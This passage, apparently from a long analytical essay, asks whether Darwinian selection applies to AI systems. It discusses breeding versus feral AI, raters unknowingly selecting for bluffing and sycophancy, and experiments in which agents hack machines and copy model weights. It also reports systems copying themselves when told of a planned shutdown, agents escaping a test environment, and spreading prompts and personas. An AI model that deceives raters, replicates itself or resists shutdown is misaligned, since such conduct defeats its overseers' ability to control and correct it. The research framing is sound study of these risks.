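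In July 2026 Boudry turned these arguments against Müller and colleagues in a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which he describes in *What Does AI Want?* as a condensed version of his earlier essay about brooms. That essay answers their objection that, once developers release a model's weights, many users copy and modify it, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that countless farmers with different preferences bred the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages, and that this was still breeding. He thinks the variety of breeders' aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type.

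He takes the same view of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues had described as edging toward the ecosystem scenario. The program keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. The tests largely determine which agents have offspring, and Boudry points out that people wrote the tests.

Müller and colleagues also argued that breeding for cognitive ability erodes control. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have far surpassed human players and are no harder to control than before. This is weak evidence, because playing better chess does not help a program mislead its testers, whereas skill at persuasion or planning might.

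### What a breeder rewards without knowing it

Breeders can control which animals reproduce without controlling which traits spread. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that Darwin placed "unconscious selection", in which people favor certain animals and change the breed without meaning to, between deliberate breeding and natural selection. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic species return to the wild, likewise attributes domestication to both deliberate selection and unintended effects of how people propagate animals and plants. In Price's equation, selection favors any trait that leads to more copies, whatever the breeder intended.

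Suppose a developer makes many versions of a model and copies each in proportion to how many of its answers human raters accept. Every version knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100. Half of the versions admit that they don't know the other 30, so they get 70 answers accepted. The other half bluff, and the raters catch 20 of the 30 false answers, so these versions get 80 accepted. The bluffers make up 53 percent of the copies after one round and 79 percent after ten. The developer has bred for dishonesty even though it controls reproduction completely.

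If the raters instead take off one point for each false answer they catch, the bluffers score 60 and disappear. With a penalty of p points, bluffing raises a model's score only if raters catch less than 1/(1 + p) of false answers. With no penalty, it raises the score unless they catch every one.

Selection has probably already favored a trait that few developers would say they wanted. Boudry describes present AI systems as helpful to the point of sycophancy, meaning that they flatter users and agree with them too readily. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so flattery can spread a system at its users' expense, which makes it selfish by Hendrycks's definition.

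Boudry and Friederich argue that it adds nothing to say a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears, because breeders wanted dogs with floppy ears. This argument works for traits that the breeder can see and likes. But a rater who accepts a bluff does not get what she wanted, and bluffing spreads only because she fails to detect it.

They also consider systems that hide their selfishness from the people selecting them. First, they argue that such a system must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Second, they see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, as a Darwinian explanation would require. The first point applies to systems that scheme but not to the bluffers, which need no motive to deceive, just as a moth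 needs none for the deceptive pattern on its wings. The second depends on how well designers detect selfishness and how heavily they penalize it.

Boudry thinks AI companies are fairly good at selecting against deceptive behavior. They retrain a model when they find such behavior, and he cites the analyst Will Rinehart, who found that successive models score better on alignment tests (tests of whether a system behaves as its makers intend). Rising scores are some evidence for Boudry's view. But a model that had only become better at passing tests would also score higher, so the scores alone can't show that hidden traits are becoming rarer.

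Müller and colleagues focus on this weakness in their reply. As AI systems grow more complex, evaluators can judge them only by their behavior, and behavioral tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a one in ten chance of showing up in 10,000 trials, but it would occur about 100 times in ten million uses.

Boudry accepts that evaluators will see only behavior, but replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing about genes. That is a good reason to call AI development breeding, but not a reason to expect it to go well. He and Friederich mention potato breeders whose new varieties turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again.

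Domestication therefore makes a drive for dominance less likely than Hendrycks supposes, since people usually notice and dislike it. It still allows traits that exploit whatever the breeder fails to measure. The repression models still apply on this view, with the breeder deciding which agents reproduce. If a developer copies the agents with the highest individual scores, an agent that takes credit for a teammate's work gains copies, just as a competitive member does in Frank's equation. If the developer gives every member of a team the same number of copies, taking credit gives an agent no more copies than its teammates get.

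### AI that goes feral

The domestication argument is conditional. Boudry and Friederich would expect the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, with some source of variation, and competed for computing time and money. They call this going feral, as when domestic animals escape and breed on their own. They add that very capable systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind.

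Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He supports a ban on self-replicating agents, but expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and that obedient AI systems could hunt down the feral ones.

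The comparison with computer viruses offers little reassurance about how defenders would do against software that evolved by itself. He and Friederich had classed most viruses as marginal cases because they don't mutate. Some do alter their own code, but the arms race so far has been mainly between human programmers.

Müller and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting security flaws in other computers. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. These cases are evidence that supervision can fail, but not that a feral population is evolving.

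### Selection on parts and methods

Drexler (2025) begins *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* by asking what selection acts on. In nature, it acts on whole organisms. Organisms that die before reproducing leave no offspring, so evolution has made self-preservation basic to animals.

In machine learning, selection acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and data, not on whole organisms. Training adjusts the parameters (the weights) to reduce errors on its tasks. Researchers choose architectures (the basic designs of networks) that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and data that lead to the behavior they want. Each is judged by whether the result does its job, and training does not reward a system's own survival.

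Drexler gives other reasons why the comparison with organisms fails. An organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing to later generations, but even a poor intermediate state of a network provides information about which way to move the weights. Laboratories can adopt useful architectures from one another, whereas bats cannot inherit the wings of birds. There is often no clear individual either, since one AI product may use dozens of models for brief tasks.

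He concludes that the default result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role but has no standing goals of its own. He does not think this makes AI safe. He too compares AI systems to domestic animals, and worries that selection for pleasing people will produce systems that are very good at giving people what they seem to want. His example of the harm is social media algorithms that maximize engagement.

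He and Boudry therefore agree on the direction of the pressure, but Drexler's account changes what the repression models should describe. Suppose a company runs ten agents on a job and gives each the same computing time. In Frank's equation, equal shares affect which members' traits reach the next generation. On Drexler's account, an agent's share of computing time doesn't affect the next model's parameters, which training sets by reducing errors. Equal shares might change how the agents behave today, but the next model would not inherit the difference. The repression models describe competition between agents, but selection acts on parameters and designs, so the company would have to change what it trains for to change the next model.

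This view holds for instances that do their work and stop, but it is less secure for whole products. Drexler writes that people deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, which is a form of selection on whole systems. A product that customers find hard to replace will last longer than one they can easily drop, even if lasting is not part of any training objective. In a note, he lists ways in which self-preserving behavior could still arise, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) and economic pressure on AI and corporations, to which he adds "beware". He calls this contingent agency because it depends on particular conditions and design choices, whereas his claim is about what happens by default.

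Self-preserving behavior can also enter through the training data. Language models learn from text by and about people who fear death and seek power, and they can reproduce those patterns in contexts that elicit them. *Instrumental succession*, a critical discussion of the idea that capable systems develop such drives by themselves, considers this mimicry a better explanation of the reported cases.

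If mimicry is the cause, repressing competition would be a poor remedy. Selection would not have produced the behavior, so removing the reward for it would not make it fade. The behavior would belong to the transmission term of Price's equation, and developers would have to correct it through the data or training.

Boudry uses Drexler's argument to deny that language models deceive in the biological sense. The future frequency of a gene for deception depends on whether the deception works. He argues that once a language model is in use, its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. That is true within a single conversation, but not if the developer trains the next version on conversations that users rated highly, because answers that fooled users then help to shape that version.

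### Persistence without descent

Rainey came to AI from the study of how new kinds of individuals evolve, as when two ancient microbes merged to form the complex cell or single cells formed animals. In 2025 he and Michael Hochberg proposed that people and AI might merge in a similar way. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarizes their proposal, in which people would supply reproduction and energy and AI would handle information. Rainey and Hochberg also warned that AI could become uncontrollable if it began to evolve by Darwinian principles itself.

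Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes by which AI could take part in evolution. In one, powerful AI systems shape human life but have no offspring. Developers retrain and update them and keep the improvements, so changes accumulate. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks present language models broadly fit it. He compares it to Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of traits acquired during life. In this case only people evolve by natural selection, though AI may change which people do well.

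On another route, AI systems would reproduce, vary and form their own lineages, creating a Darwinian population. These systems might form partnerships with people, as unrelated species do with each other. Rainey expects conflicts of interest in this case, which would require policing, sanctions or choice of partners.

On the remaining route, children inherit AI from their parents. In the example Rainey first gave in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the contents of the parents' AI devices pass to their children's devices. The Darwinian population would then consist of pairs of people and AI systems, and selection could favor pairs that worked well together.

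*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an earlier essay, also distinguishes improvement from reproduction. Its author recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The author replies that this can't happen until computers replicate themselves without human help, and that self-improvement is not replication.

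Price's equation separates change due to selection, the covariance term, from change due to transmission. Suppose a developer retrains a model that scores 0.2 on some trait, and the result scores 0.5. One model has one successor, so the covariance is zero and the whole change of 0.3 is transmission. Repressing competition could not alter it. If the developer instead makes three candidate successors, which score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and keeps only the last, the total change is 0.4. Retraining accounts for 0.3 of it, because the candidates average 0.5, and choosing among them accounts for 0.1.

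If present AI is like the single line, the repression models barely apply to it, because even if it were full of conflict over computing time or credit, the winners would leave no more descendants than the losers. If developers usually make several candidates and discard most of them, Boudry and Friederich's breeder is a better description. Which description fits depends partly on how many candidates there are at each step and how much they differ.

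The dispute is also partly about what counts as reproduction, and Rainey's position is weakest on this point. A model does not copy itself, but neither does a chromosome, which is copied by the cell's machinery, and chromosomes are a standard case for the repression models. In Rainey's own example of inherited AI, social institutions pass the devices on. If a stable rule of transmission is enough there, then a developer who copies a file of weights, modifies the copies and keeps some of them also seems to have produced offspring. Rainey recognizes the difficulty for AI lineages that replicate, and says design and evolution would be hard to separate in them.

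Rainey also describes how reproduction could begin without any AI system copying itself. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily have offspring. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, people could copy that system into new settings, where it would recruit new staff and produce a company much like the first. Market competition could then favor companies whose descendants resembled them most reliably, and he expects these companies to select and keep employees who comply with the AI's routines.

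## Whether copies of a model replicate differentially

The repression models assume that members leave different numbers of descendants because of traits their descendants inherit. The obvious place to test this for AI is running instances, which operators start and stop all day and which can compete for computing time or credit on a shared job. But all instances of a model have the same weights, so it is not clear what one could inherit that another would not.

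### What starts and ends an instance

User demand sets the number of chatbot instances, because each new conversation needs one. A company that uses agents decides how many to assign to a job. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that agents now hand parts of their work to sub-agents, so an agent can also decide to start more instances.

An instance ends when its user leaves, it finishes its task, or the operator shuts it down. It can also fill its context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The software that runs the agent may then clear the context and let the agent start afresh.

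By default, an instance passes nothing on to later instances. Each conversation starts from the same weights and standing instructions, whatever happened in the last one. A user who liked one instance may come back, but the new instance will be no more like the old one than any other instance is. The return visit helps the developer compete with other developers. The developer may also use the conversation to reinforce some behavior in a later version, but that happens through training, not copying.

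Sub-agents look more like offspring, since one instance causes another to exist. If one agent starts five sub-agents and another starts none, they have left different numbers of copies. But the five sub-agents have the same weights as all the other instances, so no trait of the weights has become more common.

### Why identical copies have no relatedness

In Price's equation, z can be any trait fixed by the weights, such as a tendency to take credit for teammates' work. If all instances run on the same weights, they all have the same z. The covariance of a constant with anything is zero, so the selection term is zero however unequally the instances are copied. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is also zero, and the average z does not change.

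Instances behave differently because they have different tasks and texts. Suppose half of a group of agents hoard computing time because of something in their tasks, and these agents start three times as many new agents as the others. The new agents get new tasks, and half of them hoard no matter which agent started them. The transmission term therefore cancels the selection term, and the share of hoarders stays at one half.

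Relatedness fails for a similar reason. It is a ratio:

r = Cov(z, Z)/Var(z)

The coefficient r is the slope of the line that best predicts the group's average trait, Z, from the member's own trait, z. It equals the covariance of z and Z divided by the variance of z. Suppose half the groups in a population consist of clones with z = 0.2 and the other half of clones with z = 0.6. Every member matches its group's average, so the covariance and the variance are both 0.04, and r is 1. If every member of every group instead has z = 0.4, the covariance and the variance are both zero, and r is 0/0, which is undefined.

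Frank's equation predicts that clones (r = 1) don't compete and need no policing, because selection acts on differences between groups. Groups of competitive clones deplete their shared resource and leave few descendants, so groups of less competitive clones replace them. This reasoning doesn't carry over to ten instances of one model. If every team runs on the same model, there is no less competitive team to replace the others. If training left the model with z = 0.9, every unpoliced team would have a group success of 0.1, and nothing in the equation would change that. Instances of one model may still cooperate very well, but their training would be the reason.

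Relatedness (r) depends on how the differences between copies are spread among teams, so it need not approach 1 as those differences become very small. However small the change to the weights, r is 1 if a developer fills a few teams of ten entirely with changed copies, and 1/10 if the developer instead puts one changed copy into each of a few teams.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, also concludes that an AI model that copies its own weights exactly can replicate but cannot evolve. He then studied very small language models that copied themselves with errors. In a population of 100, selection raised the share of exact copies among a model's offspring from 5.5 percent to 92 percent in 16 generations. Selection mostly favored accurate copying because most errors in these models are fatal.

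In another experiment, the models passed on their weights directly, with random changes. The experiment included 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and none made much progress at the simple game they were given. At the highest rate, most populations died out, and 12 stopped mutating because a variant that copied itself perfectly took over. That variant spread because none of its offspring were defective. An ordinary model also doesn't mutate when someone copies its weights as a file.

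Weights could also vary if a model trained its successor on its own output. Hintze tried this with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. After about two days on a rented chip, the successor had recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on a set of standard tests. He estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. This limits amateurs and escaped models more than large laboratories, which have far more computing power. Hintze thinks the most promising way for a capable model to evolve is to copy its weights and then train the copy further on material that is itself inherited and varied, but he knows of nobody who has tested this.

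### How saved files let agents inherit

An agent's behavior also depends on text that someone can save and reuse. Many agents keep a memory file of notes on what they have done and learned. Operators also give agents standing prompts, skills (written procedures for particular kinds of task) and tools (programs the agents can run).

*Personality self replicators* (2026), an Alignment Forum post about agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, estimates that the files that make one such agent different from another contain about 50 kilobytes of text. The weights of a large model might take up a terabyte, which is 20 million times as much. An operator who likes how one agent works can easily start ten more with the same files. The post also imagines a user who tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server while she sleeps, producing a second agent with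 the same personality.

Suppose an operator runs 100 agents on one model, 60 with file A and 40 with file B. Every week the operator replaces them all and copies the new agents' files from the old agents that seemed to do best. On average, each A agent's file goes to 1.2 new agents and each B agent's file to 0.7. The next week 72 agents have A and 28 have B, so A's share has risen by 12 percentage points. In Price's equation, with z = 1 for A and z = 0 for B, average fitness is 1 and the covariance is 0.12, which accounts for the whole change. If the ratio between the two rates stays the same, A's share is 82 percent after two weeks and 96 percent after five.

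The weights have not changed in this example. Selection acts on the files, which leave descendants. If the operator moved all the agents to a newer model, the files' lines of descent would continue, although a file that suited the old model might not suit the new one.

The rise also depends on faithful copying. Agents edit their memory files as they work and may delete whatever made A successful. They can also combine parts of several files, so a file may have several parents.

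Whether this is competition in Frank's sense depends on why A does better. File A may contain a better procedure for finding bugs, or an instruction to claim credit for teammates' work. In both cases, the operator sees only that A agents look successful and copies their files. Copying every file equally often would remove the reward for claiming credit, but would also stop the better procedure from spreading.

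Relatedness (r) has a value here too, which depends on how the operator assigns the files. If all ten members of a team get the same file and different teams get different files, r is 1. If the operator assigns files A and B at random, r is 0.1, even though all the agents run on identical weights.

The rates in this example are invented. *Personality self replicators* predicts that once such agents spread without supervision, those best at spreading will survive, change and become better at it. It offers no measurements and says researchers don't yet have a good analysis of how capable or reliable OpenClaw agents are. So it is clear how agents can inherit traits and how some traits can spread, but the size of the effect in real use is unknown.

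### AI systems that copy themselves

In the example, the operator does the copying and can stop at any time. The operator would lose that control if agents copied themselves, and several groups have tested whether agents can do so.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, told 32 AI systems to make a running copy of themselves on another computer. They gave each system access to that computer and ten attempts. Eleven of the 32 succeeded. Larger models succeeded more often, with a success rate of 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters and 70 percent for one with 123 billion. They used mainly open models, whose weights anyone can download, because a copy of an agent built on a closed model would still depend on the company's servers.

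*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which an agent first had to break into the other computer. The researchers had made these test machines easy to break into. The table gives results for the newest models they tried, and the success rates exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Whose weights it copied | Runs refused | Success rate otherwise |
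|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Another model's | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Another model's | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 13% |

Claude and GPT models are closed, so their agents installed the weights of an open Qwen model, and the highest figure therefore doesn't measure self-copying. Still, the rates have risen fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded 6 percent of the time, and GPT-5 never did. Companies have released stronger models since this study, so the table probably understates what the best systems can now do.

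Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. The success rate with Qwen3.5-122B was 19 percent for the original, 9 percent for its copy and 6 percent for the copy's copy. The later agents faced different targets, so the lower rates don't show that the copies were worse. At 6 percent, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one working copy on average, so the population would grow only if copies could make more attempts than that before someone stopped them. In one run on rented machines in four countries, a smaller Qwen model made three copies in a row without human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

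The paper lists several limits of its tests. Each test machine had a single weakness and none of a company's usual defenses. The agents knew which machine to attack. The machines also had the costly chips that large models need. Few computers on the internet have these chips, and finding ones that do is probably the hardest part of spreading in practice.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the components of self-replication separately, with 86 tasks in 20 families that cover obtaining money, computing power and model weights, setting up copies, and keeping them running. It concluded that the five leading models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by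 summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and keeping them running. According to the report, models were unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions. The institute also warns that a model could pass every component task and still fail at the complete process.

These tests measure what systems can do when asked. Air and colleagues distinguish this from propensity, which is whether a system tries to copy itself unasked. UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by late 2025. Pan and colleagues reported some cases in which a system learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to, but they had designed the scenario to test for this. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate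 under pressure from their working conditions. Such attempts therefore seem to depend heavily on the situation, and the tests don't measure how often those situations arise outside a laboratory.

Differential replication requires more than the ability or propensity to self-replicate. Copies must also come to differ, through their files or through changes to their weights, and some must leave more copies because of the difference. If a system copied itself a thousand times without error, the copies could do a great deal of damage, but they would have no heritable differences for selection to act on. The Qwen models in the table succeeded at different rates, and those differences could become differences in fitness if the models spread in one environment and competed for the same machines. In the experiment, however, the models ran separately, and the researchers decided how often each one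 tried.

### Ideas that spread between agents

Text can also spread between running agents without creating new instances. *Mind Viruses* reports experiments on prompts that lead an agent to adopt an idea and pass it to others. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One could only send messages and had instructions to promote an idea, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI over people. The agents had memory files that would outlast a wipe of their context. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the idea at the end.

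The harmless ideas generally spread better than the harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which had to pass the idea on, few agents adopted it. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited."

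This is closer to differential replication than the self-copying tests are, because some variants left more copies than others and the copies lasted in the memory files. But the researchers had bred the prompts to spread. Over several generations, a language model altered a pool of prompts and the researchers scored each one by how well it spread. The experiment shows that selection can improve a prompt's ability to spread when somebody applies it on purpose, which Müller and colleagues would call a breeder scenario. It does not show that prompts improve in this way when nobody is selecting them.

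In Frank's terms, the infected agents were harming their group. In one run with the AI supremacy prompt, agents stopped working on their task. But the team had six agents throughout, and none of them gained or lost descendants. The idea multiplied instead, so applying the repression models here would mean treating ideas as the group members and agents as the resource they compete for.

### Personas that spread between users

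The best-known case outside a laboratory is a wave of chatbot personas in 2025, which Adele Lopez reconstructed in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) from hundreds of Reddit accounts or more. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge in April, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users reported that their chatbots had awakened. The chatbots took on personas that talked about consciousness and spirals, and many users began posting what they wrote.

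Some of these posts contained what the users called "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others contained "spores", longer records meant to restore one particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds and found that about half worked, even on the later ChatGPT 5. This is fairly good evidence that prompts passed from person to person and changed how other people's chatbots behaved.

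The evidence that some personas spread because of inherited traits is weak. Lopez read public posts and had no count of how many people used each seed, and no comparison group. The personas had strikingly similar themes, but this could be because they descended from one another or because GPT-4o tended to produce that kind of persona. Lopez thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced them without prompting. In *Mind Viruses*, prompts developed similar themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance whatever idea they were promoting, and with no link to the Reddit posts except perhaps through the models' training data, so a shared tendency of the models could explain much of the similarity.

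*Persona Parasitology* criticizes most discussion of these personas as descriptive and examines what calling them parasites would predict. If personas inherit their traits, two seeds that differ in some detail should produce personas that still differ in that detail several users later. A shared tendency to produce such personas would not predict this.

*Persona self replication experiment* describes a deliberate attempt to copy a persona from these online communities. The experimenters trained a copy of GPT-4o further until it reliably supported the persona, which then directed its own transfer to an ordinary GPT-4o and to Llama 3.3, a model from a different company. They report that the transfer worked and that the original persona had trouble telling the copy from itself. If the result holds, a persona can survive a change of model. But the original persona is a poor judge of its copies,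 since a model that tends to accept whatever resembles it would accept a bad copy too. The experiment followed one persona and did not make variants compete, so it is evidence about heredity but not about selection.

*Persona self replication experiment* also recounts how the wave ended. The prompts were still online and some users wanted their personas back, but OpenAI suppressed the spread, starting with further training of its models. Because all the prompts depended on the model, OpenAI did not have to find or delete any of them. A persona that spreads among users of one company's model can lose its fitness everywhere at once, and no single breeder has that power over parasites in nature.

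### Measuring whether agents evolve

Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment", which tests how close a system is to evolving, to the checks that developers already make. Existing rules mostly cover a system's purpose, capabilities and human oversight, and would not reveal when a system that developers update from time to time had become a population of agents that persist and change. The assessment would cover the five properties listed earlier. As further conditions for release, developers would sign each variant of an agent so that they could revoke it later, run agents in isolation, keep independent logs of risky actions, and test in advance whether the agents could still be shut down in unfamiliar conditions.

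The letter is a proposal and contains no data. Its thresholds are rules that a system keeps or breaks, so they show whether evolution is possible but not how strongly it is acting. For example, an operator might let agents start other agents, write to lasting memory and reuse each other's skills, but replace every file with a standard version every month. This system would have most of the five properties, but no selected trait could build up for longer than a month.

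The lineage records that Rana and Singh want developers to keep would supply most of the missing data. For each new agent, the record would have to identify the earlier agents its files came from and include the files' contents. Counting each file's descendants gives its fitness, w, and testing the agents' behavior gives the trait value, z. Price's equation then divides the change in average z into selection and transmission. If the selection term stayed near zero over many rounds, the repression models would have little to explain.

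A positive selection term can arise by chance. If 100 new agents each copied the file of a randomly chosen old agent, A's share would typically move up or down by about five percentage points a round, so one rise from 60 percent to 72 percent would be suggestive, and a rise in every one of several rounds would be much stronger evidence. A can also gain because of where it is used. If A agents happen to work in the busiest department, the operator will start more of them whatever the file contains. Operators could rule this out by assigning A and B to agents at random across departments and comparing how often each file is copied.

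Comparing teams would then show whether the successful file, A, is competitive in Frank's sense. If agents that carry A get more copies while their teams produce no more than teams without it, A is probably gaining at its teammates' expense, and repressing that competition could help. If teams with A produce more, copying A less often would do harm.

For agents that might copy themselves, *Personality self replicators* suggests testing whether an agent can keep itself running for a week, how often it tries to, and whether it makes further copies. It recommends repeating the tests with many different personalities. Researchers could also use these repeated tests to find out whether the tendency to spread is a heritable trait of the files or about the same in every agent that runs on a given model. For personas that spread through users, researchers could release several harmless seeds that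 differ in one small detail and count the copies of each.

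## Whether selection acts inside training

Saved files spread from agent to agent without changing the model's weights. Training changes the weights, so if selection shapes a model's dispositions, it probably acts during training.

Each step of ordinary training replaces the current set of weights with a slightly different one, and the next step starts from the result. Developers may save copies, but these are backups and do not compete. Training therefore produces a chain in which each set of weights has one successor, so all of the change is transmission, not selection, as in Rainey's "persistence without descent".

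A chain has no competition to repress. But a model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and training by reward makes some answers more likely. Their probabilities add up to one, so an answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. If anything competes inside training, it is these answers or the behaviors that produce them.

### The replicator equation in a model's choices

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how the mix of types in a large population changes. If p_k is the share of type k in the population, f_k is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness, then

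dp_k/dt = p_k(f_k − f̄)

Types with above-average fitness become more common, and the rest become rarer.

A simple model of learning leads to the same equation. Suppose an AI model chooses among K behaviors, such as working through a problem, guessing, or refusing to answer. It has a number θ_k, called a logit, for each behavior, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(θ_k)/Σ_j exp(θ_j)

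Let R_k be the average reward for behavior k, and let R̄ = Σ_j p_jR_j be the model's average reward. Raising θ_k slightly raises p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_jp_k. Adding up the effects on R̄ gives the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the logits raise the average reward fastest:

∂R̄/∂θ_k = p_k(R_k − R̄)

The gradient treats equal changes in the logits as equally large steps, although their effects on the model's behavior can be very different. The natural gradient instead measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. If the logits change at rates v_k, the probabilities change at rates p_k(v_k − v̄), where v̄ = Σ_j p_jv_j. The natural gradient is the set of rates v_k for which these changes equal the plain gradient:

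p_k(v_k − v̄) = p_k(R_k − R̄)

(In the usual terms, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix.) The solution is v_k = R_k, so each logit rises at a rate equal to its behavior's reward. Adding the same constant to every logit would make no difference. The probabilities then change at the rates

dp_k/dt = p_k(R_k − R̄)

This is the replicator equation, with reward in place of fitness.

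It also agrees with the selection term of Price's equation. If behavior k has a trait z_k, such as its length, the average of z changes at the rate Cov(R, z). The transmission term is zero because the behaviors stay the same and only their probabilities change. If every behavior earns the same reward, the covariance is zero and the probabilities don't change either.

### How plain policy gradient differs

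Plain policy gradient moves each logit at the rate p_k(R_k − R̄) and leaves out the correction. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared the resulting change in probabilities with the replicator equation:

dp_k/dt = p_k[p_k(R_k − R̄) − Σ_j p_j²(R_j − R̄)]

The extra p_k inside the brackets makes rare behaviors slow to spread. Suppose a behavior with a probability of 1 percent earns a reward of 1, and the only alternative earns 0. Its probability rises at a rate of 0.0099 under the replicator equation and about 0.0002 under plain policy gradient, 50 times slower. With the same step size, it reaches 50 percent after 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and 54 under policy gradient.

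Hennes and colleagues showed the effect in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side. The opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. A player using policy gradient learned to play heads so thoroughly that it was slow to switch to tails. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the player's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The shortfall stayed constant for a player using Hedge, a method that follows the replicator equation when its steps are very small.

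Policy gradient also differs from the replicator equation when two behaviors earn the same reward. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between them stays constant. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that under plain policy gradient the more common behavior keeps widening its lead.

The equations also assume that each behavior has its own logit, whereas a language model produces all its behaviors from the same weights. Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether behaviors still rise and fall as units in a small language model with a billion parameters. They first trained it on examples of two characters, Alice and Bob, answering multiple-choice questions, each labeled A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the opposite. The trained model answered as each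 character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers, using only questions labeled A.

The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the 65 percent it had scored before the researchers changed it. Its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero. Training on B selected Bob instead.

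This closely resembles selection, because one type replaced another and refusing under label B spread by coming with a rewarded trait, much as a harmful gene can spread by sitting next to a useful one on a chromosome. But Alice and Bob were never separate models, and no copy of the weights outlived another. The researchers also built in the two characters deliberately, and they don't claim that ordinary training failures look like this.

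### Scoring answers against each other

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is now a standard way to train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model answers each prompt several times, and the program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then turns each reward R_i into an advantage:

advantage_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures how much they differ. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when rewards are 0 or 1, the strength of the whole update for a prompt equals σ. The table shows this calculation for four answers.

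| Rewards | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Strength of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

In a group of four, a right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 if the other three are wrong but only 0.58 if two of them are right. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that one answer's advantage can therefore rise only if others' fall. For ordinary rewards, this is mostly a result of how advantages are calculated, not of competition between the answers. The model writes each answer separately, and nothing in one answer affects whether another is right. Subtracting the group's average reduces the noise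 in the update without changing its average direction.

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. With eight answers per prompt, if the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, all eight answers will be wrong about two thirds of the time. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 math problems, all eight answers would get the same reward in 44 percent of groups.

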